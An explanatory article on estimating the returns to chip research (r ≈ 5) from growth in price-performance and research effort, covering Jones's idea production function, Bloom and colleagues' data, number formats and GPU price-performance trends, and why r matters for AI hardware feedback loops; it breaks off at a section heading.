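# Estimating the returns to chip research from growth in price-performance and research effort

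## What the returns parameter for chip research measures

The returns parameter for chip research, usually written r, is the number of times that chip price-performance, or computing speed per dollar, doubles when research effort doubles once. The usual estimate is about 5. Economists developed this way of estimating returns to study why economies need more and more researchers to keep growing at the same pace. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) later adopted it because AI runs on chips and may come to do most of the work of designing them.

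Calculating r takes two series of figures over the same years, one for the quality of chips and one for the research behind them.

### Price-performance and research input

Price-performance is usually measured in FLOP/s per dollar, where FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and one operation is a single addition or multiplication. It rises when chips get faster or cheaper, and it can rise even when they get much more expensive, as long as their speed grows by a larger factor. This has happened with AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI hardware, compared the P100, launched in 2016, with the recent GB300, both from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times the P100's launch price but has roughly 200 times the performance, so its price-performance is about 37 times as high.

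Price-performance leaves out the software that runs on the chip, so the r of chip research concerns only the hardware. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, and a substantial fraction of that fall came from software.

Economists have often used an older measure, the number of transistors (microscopic switches) on a chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years. Price-performance has grown at a similar but not identical pace. In an earlier study of 470 graphics processors that went on sale between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that it doubled every 2.46 years. The estimate of r therefore depends on the choice of measure.

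Research input is the effort that people and firms put into making chips better, and it is spread over many companies. NVIDIA designs processors but owns no chip factories, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the processors, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) count research and design across the whole industry as work on chip technology. They keep it separate from chip production, which means building more factories and making more chips. A second factory that makes the same chip adds computing power without making the chip any better.

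Firms publish their research spending more readily than their number of researchers, so measures of research input usually start from spending. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. They divided this spending by the average income of college-educated men in the United States, a stand-in for the wages of skilled workers. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many skilled workers the money could have hired. By this measure, chip research grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

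### Growth rates and doubling times

Both series grow by multiplication, so it is natural to describe them by a doubling time or a growth rate. Growth rates in this literature are nearly always log growth rates, which treat growth as compounding continuously instead of once a year. The log growth rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time. Transistor counts that double every two years have a log growth rate of 0.693 / 2 = 0.35, or 35% a year.

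The same counts are about 41% higher at the end of a year than at its start, because growth compounds within the year. This figure and the 35% log rate describe the same trend, but the choice between them affects r. Effective research on chips grew at a log rate of 6.8% a year, doubling roughly every ten years, and dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of 5.1. Using year-on-year increases for both series would give 41 divided by 7.0, or 5.9. This is higher because compounding inflates the faster series more than the slower one. Only log rates are proportional to the number of doublings, which is what r counts.

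### The meaning of r

The figure of 5 is the ratio of the two doubling times. In the roughly ten years that chip research took to double once, the number of transistors on a chip doubled five times. Treating that ratio as the return to research requires a model of how research turns into progress, and both series must have grown steadily for a long time.

If r is 5 and the world permanently doubled its chip research, chips would eventually have 32 times the price-performance they would otherwise have had, because five doublings multiply to 32. Davidson and colleagues point out that today's technology rests on all the research done so far, so doubling the workforce does not immediately double the technology. The full gain arrives only as accumulated research approaches twice what it would otherwise have been. Suppose chip research would have grown at 6.8% a year anyway and instead jumps to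 twice the level it would have had each year, with no effort wasted through duplication. The standard growth model then puts price-performance at about 7 times what it would otherwise have been after ten years, 16 times after twenty and 27 times after forty.

Even when r is high, chip research can get much harder after enough doublings of the technology. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of AI forecasting from 2023, each doubling takes more research than the one before by a factor of 2 to the power 1/r, which is about 15% more each time at r = 5. Transistor counts doubled some 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so at r = 5, keeping up the same pace would have required a nearly 20-fold rise in research effort, close to the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues measured.

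Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for crops, for individual firms and for the productivity of the whole American economy. Among the fields in which they found ideas getting harder to find, semiconductors had the mildest diminishing returns. Their figures for the whole economy imply an r of about 0.3, which means that permanently doubling research would eventually raise productivity by a little over a fifth. Research productivity has nevertheless fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to demand for better chips, which have so many uses that firms have kept adding researchers despite the falling yield from each one.

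### Why forecasters care whether r is above 1

While people do the research, r determines how fast chips improve for a given growth in the number of researchers. This parameter matters more if AI takes over the work, because better chips would then run more AI researchers, who would design better chips. This cycle is called the hardware feedback loop.

Suppose that AI does all chip research, that the budget for running it stays fixed, and that twice the computing power does twice the research. Whenever price-performance doubles, the same budget then pays for twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes more research than the last, because the easier improvements have already been made. If r = 1, the next doubling takes exactly twice as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time. If r is above 1, it takes less than twice as much research, and each doubling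 arrives sooner than the one before. If r is below 1, it takes more than twice as much, and each doubling takes longer.

At r = 5, each doubling needs 15% more research than the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes about 57% as long. If one doubling took two years, the next three would take about 14 months, 8 months, and between 4 and 5 months. At r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes twice as long. Successive doublings would then take two years, four years, and eight years.

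Davidson and colleagues give human population as a historical example of accelerating growth. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to grow it, which allowed still more people. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next doublings took roughly 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. They add that such acceleration is always one part of an S-shaped curve, because r falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. The intervals in the chip example would also stop shrinking at those limits, and probably sooner, because new designs have to be made in factories that take years to build.

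Formal models give the same threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much the flow of new improvements rises when a technology gets 1% better and outside inputs such as human labour are held fixed. If the flow rises by less than 1%, growth fades. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth stays constant, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates without outside help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves the corresponding result for AI software, that growth fades when the return is below 1 and settles at a constant rate when it equals 1.

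Cunningham and colleagues' test also guards against misreading r = 5. In semiconductors, as in other traditional industries, they put the response well below 1% when the number of researchers stays fixed. Chip progress has kept its pace because firms kept hiring more researchers, and it would have slowed without that growth, whatever the value of r. An r above 1 implies acceleration only once better chips supply the extra researchers. Nothing in the record since 1971 shows that feedback loop, and the estimate of 5 comes entirely from a period in which people did the research.

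### Origins of the method

The underlying model comes from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Jones was responding to theories, above all one that Paul Romer published in 1990, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its number of researchers, so that doubling the researchers would permanently double the growth rate. He objected that this did not fit the record of the industrialised economies. Bloom and colleagues later estimated that American research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth fell.

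Jones kept the idea that research drives growth but let ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady growth needs steadily growing research. Economists call this model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, while the long-run growth rate depends on outside conditions such as population growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) condenses the theory into one relation, in which long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. The estimate of r for chips rearranges this relation, dividing the growth rate of chip price-performance by the growth rate of chip research effort.

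Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb supplied the data in a 2020 article, the published version of their 2017 working paper. They tested whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth within a single field. Chips, with their famous growth record, were the article's leading example of a field where this is not possible. The return to chip research was a by-product of that test, and the article contains no AI forecast.

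Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) brought the method into AI forecasting. To estimate how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, Davidson needed a rule for how research spending improves hardware and software. He used the semi-endogenous model and measured hardware by price-performance instead of transistor counts, which gave him an r of 5.2 for recent graphics processors.

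In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey ways of estimating r. They call dividing one growth rate by another the "naive" method, good for rough estimates, and recommend statistical methods where the data allow. More recently, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors instead of a single technology, with progress in one making research in the others more productive. In their simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years, but this result depends on how strongly each sector responds to research.

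## From the idea production function to a ratio of growth rates

Dividing the growth rate of chip price-performance by the growth rate of chip research effort gives the return to research, r, only under a particular model of progress. Jones proposed this model in 1995. It is a single equation for how fast a technology improves, which economists call an idea production function. The formula for r follows from it in a few lines of algebra.

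### The idea production function

Erdil and colleagues write the equation as

gA = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, which for chips could be price-performance or the number of transistors, and gA is its log growth rate, so 0.35 means 35% a year. I is the research input at the same moment, such as the effective number of researchers. The three Greek letters are constants that economists try to estimate from data.

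Theta (θ) sets the scale. Its value depends on the units, so counting researchers in thousands instead of individually changes only θ.

Lambda (λ) determines how much the growth rate rises when more people do research at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is 1, the growth rate doubles. If λ is 0.5, it rises by only 41%, perhaps because rival firms are working out the same design in parallel.

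Beta (β) governs how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. When A doubles and research stays the same, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(−β). At β = 0.2, roughly the value for chips, each doubling of the technology cuts the growth rate by 13%. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3.1 for the whole American economy, at which one doubling of productivity would cut the growth rate to about an eighth of its earlier value.

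When β is positive, ideas get harder to find in the sense that the same researchers cannot keep up the same percentage growth, but their absolute gains can still rise. At β = 0.2, doubling the transistor count lowers the growth rate by 13%, but the growth now applies to twice as many transistors, so the same researchers add 74% more transistors each year than before. Absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1, as it is in the estimate for the whole economy.

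Older theories are special cases of the equation. Setting β to 0 and λ to 1 gives Romer's model, in which progress never gets harder. Setting both to 0 makes technology grow at the rate θ regardless of research effort.

The value of r also depends on how A is measured. Erdil and colleagues advise using a measure that would eventually grow exponentially if research did. The transistor count meets this condition, but the number of times it has doubled since 1971 does not, because that number rises by the same amount each year and so its percentage growth keeps falling. Even among measures that grow exponentially, the choice affects r. If one index of chip quality is the square of another, it grows twice as fast and gives an r twice as large for the same chips and researchers. This is why r can differ between transistor counts and price-performance.

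### From the equation to the growth ratio

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides turns the product into a sum:

ln gA = ln θ − β × ln A + λ × ln I

The next step is to ask how each term changes over time. The logarithm of any quantity changes at that quantity's log growth rate, so ln A changes at the rate gA and ln I at the rate gI, the growth rate of research input. Theta is constant and drops out, which leaves

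rate of change of ln gA = λ × gI − β × gA

The left side is the rate at which the technology's growth rate is itself rising or falling. On the right, growth in research raises the growth rate and advances in the technology lower it. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.2 and research grows by 7% a year. If the technology grows at 35% a year, the negative term is 0.2 × 35% = 7%, which cancels the effect of growing research, so growth stays at 35%. At 45% the negative term would be 9%, and the growth rate would fall by 2% of itself each year. At 25% it would be only 5%, and the growth rate would rise. The growth rate therefore moves towards 35% from either side, though slowly, since a small gap takes about ten years to halve.

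A technology whose growth rate has settled in this way is on a balanced growth path. The left side of the equation is then zero, so λ × gI = β × gA, and rearranging gives

r = λ / β = gA / gI

This is the growth-ratio estimate. It requires only that gA be constant in the data, because research must then be growing at a constant rate too.

Because θ drops out, estimating r doesn't require knowing the absolute amount of research. Bloom and colleagues collected spending from a few dozen firms, which certainly misses some chip research. This biases r only if the missing share changed between 1971 and 2014. For example, if their firms had done half of all chip research in 1971 and all of it in 2014, the true input would have risen 9-fold instead of 18-fold, and r would be about 6.7 instead of 5.1.

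### The version in cumulative research

The equation so far describes progress at one moment. To find how far a technology gets over a whole period, multiply both sides by A^β, which moves every A to the left and leaves only research on the right. The left side is then the speed at which A^β rises, divided by β. Adding up all the small changes between two dates, t1 and t2, gives

A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = β × θ × (sum of I^λ from t1 to t2)

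If λ is 1, the sum is the total research done between the two dates, and each unit of research adds the same amount to A^β, whenever it takes place. For chips, β is near 0.2, so A^β is roughly the fifth root of the technology level. Each doubling of the technology level multiplies that root by about 1.15, so each doubling requires about 15% more research than the one before.

Now let S stand for all research up to the present, and suppose that the technology started from a level low enough to ignore. The equation becomes

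A = (β × θ × S)^(1/β)

Technology A therefore grows as cumulative research S to the power 1/β, so doubling S doubles A 1/β times. When λ is 1, 1/β equals r, which many AI forecasters define as the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

Under steady growth, this definition and the growth ratio give the same number, even though one uses all the research ever done and the other uses the research done each year. This is because the total and the yearly flow grow at the same rate. If research has always grown at 6.8% a year, the total so far equals this year's flow divided by 0.068, or about 15 years of work at the current pace, so the total doubles whenever the flow does.

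The agreement breaks down if the count of cumulative research starts too late. Suppose research grew at 6.8% a year throughout, but an economist counts it only from 1971, when the data begin. Between 1981 and 2014 this count rises 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while the true total, which includes earlier research, rises only about 9-fold, or 3.2 doublings. Transistor counts doubled 16.7 times in those years. Dividing this by the doublings in research gives an r of 4.0 with the count from 1971, instead of the correct 5.1.

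The error is this large because β is small. At 35% a year, the transistor count rose about 33-fold between 1971 and 1981, so the 1971 count looks negligible next to the 1981 count. But the fifth root of the count only doubled, so the research behind the 1971 chips still made up half of the 1981 total. Erdil and colleagues recommend comparing against a date so early that its A^β is negligible. They admit that such a date is hard to choose without already knowing β, and that there are few fields where one can assume the equation has held indefinitely far into the past.

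When λ is below 1, "doubling cumulative research" is ambiguous. It could mean doing twice as much research at every date, which multiplies the sum of I^λ by 2^λ and the technology by 2^(λ/β), so the technology doubles r times. It could also mean keeping research at a constant level for twice as long. That doubles the sum and gives 1/β doublings, because no extra people are working at the same time and duplication doesn't increase. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, twice the research at every date gives 5 doublings and twice the time gives 10. The ratio of growth rates is 5 in this case. The two meanings give the same answer only when λ = 1, so definitions of r based on cumulative input usually assume λ = 1, explicitly or implicitly.

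### The estimator that Bloom and colleagues used

Bloom and colleagues took a slightly different route to β. They calculated research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. With λ = 1, dividing both sides of the idea production function by I gives

research productivity = gA / I = θ × A^(−β)

Research productivity therefore depends only on how advanced the technology already is. Comparing two dates removes θ, and taking logs gives β as the fall in the log of research productivity divided by the rise in the log of A. In annual terms,

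β = (rate at which research productivity falls) / gA

At β = 0.2, research productivity falls by 2% for every 10% rise in the technology, with both measured in logs.

Research productivity is gA divided by I, so it falls at the growth rate of research minus any growth in gA itself. Substituting this into the formula gives

β = (gI − rate of change of ln gA) / gA

If gA is constant, the second term in the bracket is zero and β is gI / gA, the inverse of the growth ratio. If gA is changing, the second term corrects for the change. Suppose that transistor growth had slowed from 40% a year in 1971 to 30% in 2014, averaging 35%, while research grew at 6.8% a year. The plain growth ratio would still be 5.1. But the growth rate would have fallen by about 0.7% of its value each year even as research grew, which suggests that progress was getting harder faster than the ratio implies. The corrected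 β is (6.8 + 0.7) / 35, or 0.21, and r is 4.7. If growth had been speeding up, the correction would have raised r instead.

For the American economy, the two methods give similar answers. Erdil and colleagues divide productivity growth of 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 by research growth of 5.15% and get an r of 0.27, while Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 implies 0.32. The likely reason for the gap is that Bloom and colleagues' estimate begins in 1930. Research effort grew more slowly over that longer period, by roughly 4% a year, and dividing by a smaller number gives a higher r. The correction cannot explain the gap, because American productivity growth slowed over the long run, which lowers the corrected r.

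The formula strictly requires growth rates at two instants, but yearly data are too noisy to provide them. Bloom and colleagues therefore used averages over longer periods, about a decade each for the whole economy. This introduces a small error because the technology improves and research gets harder during each period. Erdil and colleagues show that the error depends mainly on the difference in growth within the two periods, relative to the growth between them. They estimate it at a few percent of β for the American economy. In the example of slowing transistor growth, with averages over a decade at each end, it would be about 3%.

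Erdil and colleagues still advise against the method, because anyone with enough data to apply it can solve the cumulative equation for β directly and avoid the approximation. They agree that it gave good results where Bloom and colleagues used it. For chips, the objection makes no practical difference, because Bloom and colleagues treated transistor growth as constant, and the errors cancel exactly when a technology grows by the same factor in both periods.

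### The calculation for Moore's law

All the figures for chips come from the 2020 article, which takes transistor growth as a constant 35% a year. According to a summary of the article by the American Economic Association, its publisher, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. Because transistor growth was constant, research input grew by 6.8% a year.

Growth of 6.8% a year for the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies research by 18.6, which fits the 18-fold rise that Bloom and colleagues report. Some later work puts research growth at 7.4% a year, but that would multiply research about 24-fold over the same period, so it does not match the published series.

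With these figures, β is 6.8 / 35 = 0.194, and r is 1 / 0.194, or 5.1. The usual figure of 5 comes from inverting the published table's β, which is rounded to 0.2.

Using 5 instead of 5.1 makes little difference by itself, but the error compounds over a long period. With an exponent of 5, the 18.6-fold increase in research implies that transistor counts rose about 2.2-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. At 35% a year, they actually rose about 3.4-million-fold.

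The larger problem is that a printed 0.2 can stand for any β from 0.15 to 0.25, and the corresponding values of r run from 6.7 down to 4. This matters because the published checks on the estimate fall within that range. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation with two other wage series for converting research spending into researchers: one that rises a percentage point a year faster than the earnings of college graduates, and GDP per person in current dollars. Research productivity then fell by 5.8% and 5.6% a year, and the appendix gives β as 0.2 in both cases.

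| Source of the growth rate | Growth of research input, per year | β before rounding | β as printed or rounded | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate cited in some later work | 7.4% | 0.211 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Bloom and colleagues, main series | 6.8% | 0.194 | 0.2 | 5.1 |
| Bloom and colleagues, faster wage growth | 5.8% | 0.166 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| Bloom and colleagues, GDP per person | 5.6% | 0.160 | 0.2 | 6.3 |

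The choice of wage series doesn't change β when it is rounded to one decimal place, but it changes r by about a fifth. Bloom and colleagues had no reason to print more digits, since they wanted to know whether β was above zero, and both 0.16 and 0.19 are. Forecasters use the inverse of β, which magnifies small differences when β is small, so they are better off calculating r from the growth rates.

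### What the ratio leaves open

The ratio of growth rates determines λ/β, but not λ or β separately. On a balanced growth path gA is constant, so the product A^(−β) × I^λ in the idea production function must be constant too. Multiplying both exponents by the same number raises this product to a power, which gives another constant, and adjusting θ then restores the original growth rate. An industry with λ = 1 and β = 0.194 and one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.097 would therefore leave identical records of steady 35% growth. Erdil and colleagues likewise note that a regression can recover only the ratio if technology and research both grow exponentially.

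Bloom and colleagues deal with this by setting λ to 1. This doesn't affect r on a balanced path, because any other value of λ would change β in the same proportion. Their β for chips is best read as an estimate of β/λ. If the true λ were 0.75, the true β would be about 0.15, and r would still be 5.1.

When growth is not constant, the choice of λ affects r, because λ determines how much added difficulty a given change in gA implies. In the example where transistor growth slows from 40% to 30%, r is 4.7 if λ is 1 and 4.3 if λ is 0.5. As λ increases, the correction shrinks and r approaches the plain growth ratio of 5.1. Erdil and colleagues prove this for any research input that rises continuously, even if not at a steady rate.

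The choice of λ also affects how quickly extra research improves chips. The earlier example, in which a permanent doubling of research made chips about 7 times better after ten years and 27 times better after forty, assumed that λ is 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, r is still 5, but chips are only about 3 times better after ten years and 15 times better after forty. Chips eventually become 32 times better in both cases, but this takes much longer in the second, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the historical growth ratio.

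Some evidence suggests that λ is below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Sequeira and Neves that combined many earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time. Few people who use r = 5 for chips have an estimate of λ for the chip industry.

Using the ratio to estimate returns to research also requires assuming that λ is above zero. If λ and β were both zero, chips would improve by 35% a year whatever anyone spent on research, and the data would look the same. Dividing 35 by 6.8 would still give 5.1, but that would be the ratio of two unrelated growth rates.

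## Measuring output: which chip improvement counts

The 35% in the Moore's law calculation is the growth rate of transistors per chip. Chip buyers care more about how fast a chip computes, what it costs and how much electricity it uses. These have changed at different rates, so r depends on the measure chosen. If research input grows 7% a year (the measured rate is 6.8%), Moore's law gives an r of 5.0, and each extra percentage point of output growth adds about 0.14 to r.

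### Transistors per chip

A transistor count doesn't measure the cost or speed of the transistors. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the cost of a transistor as the cost of processing a unit area of silicon multiplied by the transistor's area. Chip makers roughly halved that area with each new generation of manufacturing technology, which arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after that. If processing costs per unit area had stayed constant, the cost of a transistor would have fallen by 21% a year at first and by almost 30% a year later.

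Intel, which makes its own processors, published figures for 2002 to 2014 that imply log growth of about 26% a year in transistors per unit of area, but also 8% a year in the cost of processing that area. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by only 18% a year. With research growing at 7% a year, r is 3.7 if output is measured by density and 2.6 if it is measured by cost. Flamm treats Intel's figures with some caution because the area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% in every generation from 2002 to 2012, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

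The speed of ordinary processors also stopped rising in step with the transistor count. Until about 2004, smaller transistors switched faster, so new chips ran existing programs faster. Then faster switching began to produce more heat than cheap cooling could remove, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. Extra cores speed up a program only if programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time. Flamm found that the speed of Intel's desktop processors on standard test programs rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Converted to log growth rates, these give an r of 6.6, 4.1 and 2.3.

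### Speed and number formats

Graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips for AI, avoid much of this problem because the arithmetic in AI models splits easily into parallel parts. A GPU's speed in FLOP/s depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Some scientific computing needs 64 bits (FP64). AI developers long relied on 32 (FP32) and have moved towards 16 (FP16) or fewer. Shorter numbers take up less memory and chip space, so halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

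*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles the peak speeds of 102 GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Speed doubled every 1.43 years in FP16 and every 1.67 years in FP32. In FP64 it doubled every 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years on chips with few. These are log growth rates of 48%, 41%, 34% and 18% a year. If A were measured by speed alone, r could be anywhere from 2.6 to 6.9 depending on the number format and chip type, even for one company's chips over roughly the same years.

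Much of the FP16 growth comes from two design changes. In 2016 NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that together they raised FP16 speed about tenfold. Over 18 years, that accounts for about 13 of the 48 percentage points of yearly growth. Research produced this gain and AI developers benefit from it, so it belongs in A, but it will be hard to repeat. Shortening the numbers further also has a limit, because a 16-bit number can be halved only four times before it reaches a single bit, and NVIDIA's newest chips already compute with 4-bit numbers.

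FP64 performance has grown slowly mostly because of NVIDIA's priorities. AI rarely needs 64-bit numbers, so NVIDIA has used the space on its chips for shorter formats. Its fastest FP64 chip dates from 2022. AMD kept more 64-bit units, and in 2025 it sold a chip that was 63 times as fast in FP64 as NVIDIA's best chip of that year. A low r for FP64 is therefore weak evidence of what chip research could have achieved.

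Switching to a shorter number format partway through a series inflates measured growth. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has said that the company's AI chips became 1,000 times faster between 2016 and 2024. This figure compares the 16-bit speed of a 2016 chip with the 4-bit speed of a 2024 chip, and it relies on the newer chip skipping half of the numbers because they are zero. A thousandfold gain in eight years is a log rate of 86% a year and would put r above 12. Shorter numbers account for a factor of about 4 and skipped zeros for a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 125-fold, or 60% a year, and r is 8.6.

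### From speed to speed per dollar

Even in a single format, speed per chip can rise because chips get larger and more expensive, even if the technology is no better. NVIDIA's latest generations join two pieces of silicon in one package, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as one GPU. Release prices in their data doubled every 5.03 years, a log growth rate of 14% a year. Subtracting this from the growth rate of speed gives price-performance growth of about 35% a year in FP16 and 28% in FP32. In FP64, the result is 20% for chips with many 64-bit units and 5% for chips with few.

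Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted trends directly to speed per dollar, using the 68 chips for which they could find a price. In logs, it grew 34% a year in FP16, 27% in FP32 and 5% for chips with few 64-bit units, so the two methods nearly agree. These rates give r values of 4.9, 3.9 and 0.7. For chips with many 64-bit units, the subtraction gives an r of 2.8. The usual estimate of 5 therefore fits the 16-bit speed of these chips but not their 64-bit speed.

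The choice of chips matters less than the number format. When Del Sozzo and colleagues used only the fastest GPU of each year, FP16 speed grew by 52% a year in logs, but prices rose by 20%, because the best chips' prices have risen faster than those of other chips. Speed per dollar grew by about 32% a year, which gives an r of 4.5.

### Compound rates and log rates

These subtractions work only with log rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues publish compound annual growth rates of 62.3% for FP16 speed and 14.8% for price. A chip that is 1.623 times as fast and 1.148 times as expensive offers 1.41 times the speed per dollar, so speed per dollar grows 41% a year, not the 47.5% found by subtracting one rate from the other.

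As with transistor counts, dividing compound rates overstates r. Suppose that price-performance and research grow at compound rates of 37% and 7.4% a year. Dividing these gives 5.0, which appears to confirm the usual estimate. In logs, the same rates are 31.5% and 7.1%, so r is 4.4. Dividing the compound 37% by the log 7.1% overstates r even more, giving 5.2.

With falling prices, the error makes r too low instead of too high. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate by Baily and colleagues that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell by 24% a year. A dollar therefore bought 32% more speed each year, which is a log growth rate of 27%. With research growing at a log rate of 7%, r is 3.9, while dividing 24 by 7 would give 3.4.

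### Price-performance since 2006

Epoch AI's price-performance trends differ largely because of which chips it counted and how. In its study of 470 GPUs, price-performance measured with FP32 speeds doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 of those GPUs that researchers had used in well-known machine learning projects, the doubling time was 2.07 years, with a much wider interval of 1.54 to 3.13. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster trend came from laboratories buying better chips over time, which would raise the trend even if the technology improved no faster. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

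Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) estimated that the price-performance of machine learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, estimated compound growth of 30% a year. When Epoch AI compares leading GPUs, it adds a share of the server's cost to each chip's price.

Epoch AI now estimates a higher rate, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%). Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the same rate, which means doubling every 1.7 years. This is 40% a year in logs, which gives an r of 5.7. Uncertainty in output growth alone gives r a range of 4.4 to 7.2.

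| Series | Years | Doubling time of price-performance | Log growth per year | r if research grows 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 28% | 4.0 |
| Epoch AI, 26 machine learning GPUs, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 33% | 4.8 |
| Epoch AI, best GPUs each month, FP32 | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 23% | 3.4 |
| Rahman | to 2024 | 2.6 years | 26% | 3.7 |
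| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years | 34% | 4.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years | 27% | 3.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP64, few 64-bit units | 2007–2025 | 14.4 years | 5% | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 40% | 5.7 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why Rahman's rate is lower than their FP16 rate. Epoch AI's data covered about 170 devices of many kinds, including some that few people use, and tracked tensor cores separately from ordinary ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues pool the two kinds of core because they compete for the same space on the chip. Their measure suits a question about AI work better, since AI developers use whichever core is faster.

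Unlike the older series, Epoch AI's newest one weights each chip by the money spent on it, so it follows what buyers bought and rises when they switch to a new generation. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips took over. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 it rose 2.5-fold, which is 34% a year in logs, somewhat less than the fitted trend. The 37-fold gain from the P100 to the GB300, which came out nine years later, supports the higher rate, since it is also 40% a year.

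In another change, Epoch AI's new series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip gets no credit merely for computing with shorter numbers. This only partly solves the problem, because a designer can favour one format. By NVIDIA's specifications, its B300 chip performs 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bits gives scores of 36,000 and 56,000. American export rules, which define chip performance in this way, use the higher score.

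### Memory and electricity

Chips typically reach between 20% and 70% of their peak speed in machine learning, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that processors wait for data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processing units, doubled only every 3.41 years in the GPUs that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied. Bandwidth per dollar grew by 7.5% a year in logs, and memory capacity per dollar grew by 8.6%.

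Measuring A by memory bandwidth per dollar gives an r of 1.1, barely above the level at which the hardware feedback loop speeds up. This probably understates the returns to memory research. The calculation divides bandwidth by the price of the whole GPU, so the rising price of the processor makes progress in memory look slower. The research input should also be different, because separate companies develop much of the memory.

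How much memory limits AI depends on the task. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index, introduced in November 2026, that combines a chip's speed, memory and links to other chips to measure how well it runs AI models. By this index, the capacity of AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Growth in FLOP/s thus understated the improvement in chips for this kind of work, at least in that year.

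Price-performance also leaves out electricity use. Speed per watt has often grown faster than speed per dollar, because power use has risen more slowly than prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed per watt of each year's fastest GPU rose by 44% a year in logs, which would make r 6.3. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman) gives a rate equal to 34% in logs, which would make r 4.8.

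Speed per watt leaves out the price of the chip, so neither measure is complete. If electricity makes up a fifth of the lifetime cost of one of the fastest GPUs, weighting the 32% growth in speed per dollar and the 44% growth in speed per watt by their shares of that cost gives about 34%. This raises r from 4.5 to 4.9, a small change compared with the effect of choosing another number format.

### Seller margins and price indexes

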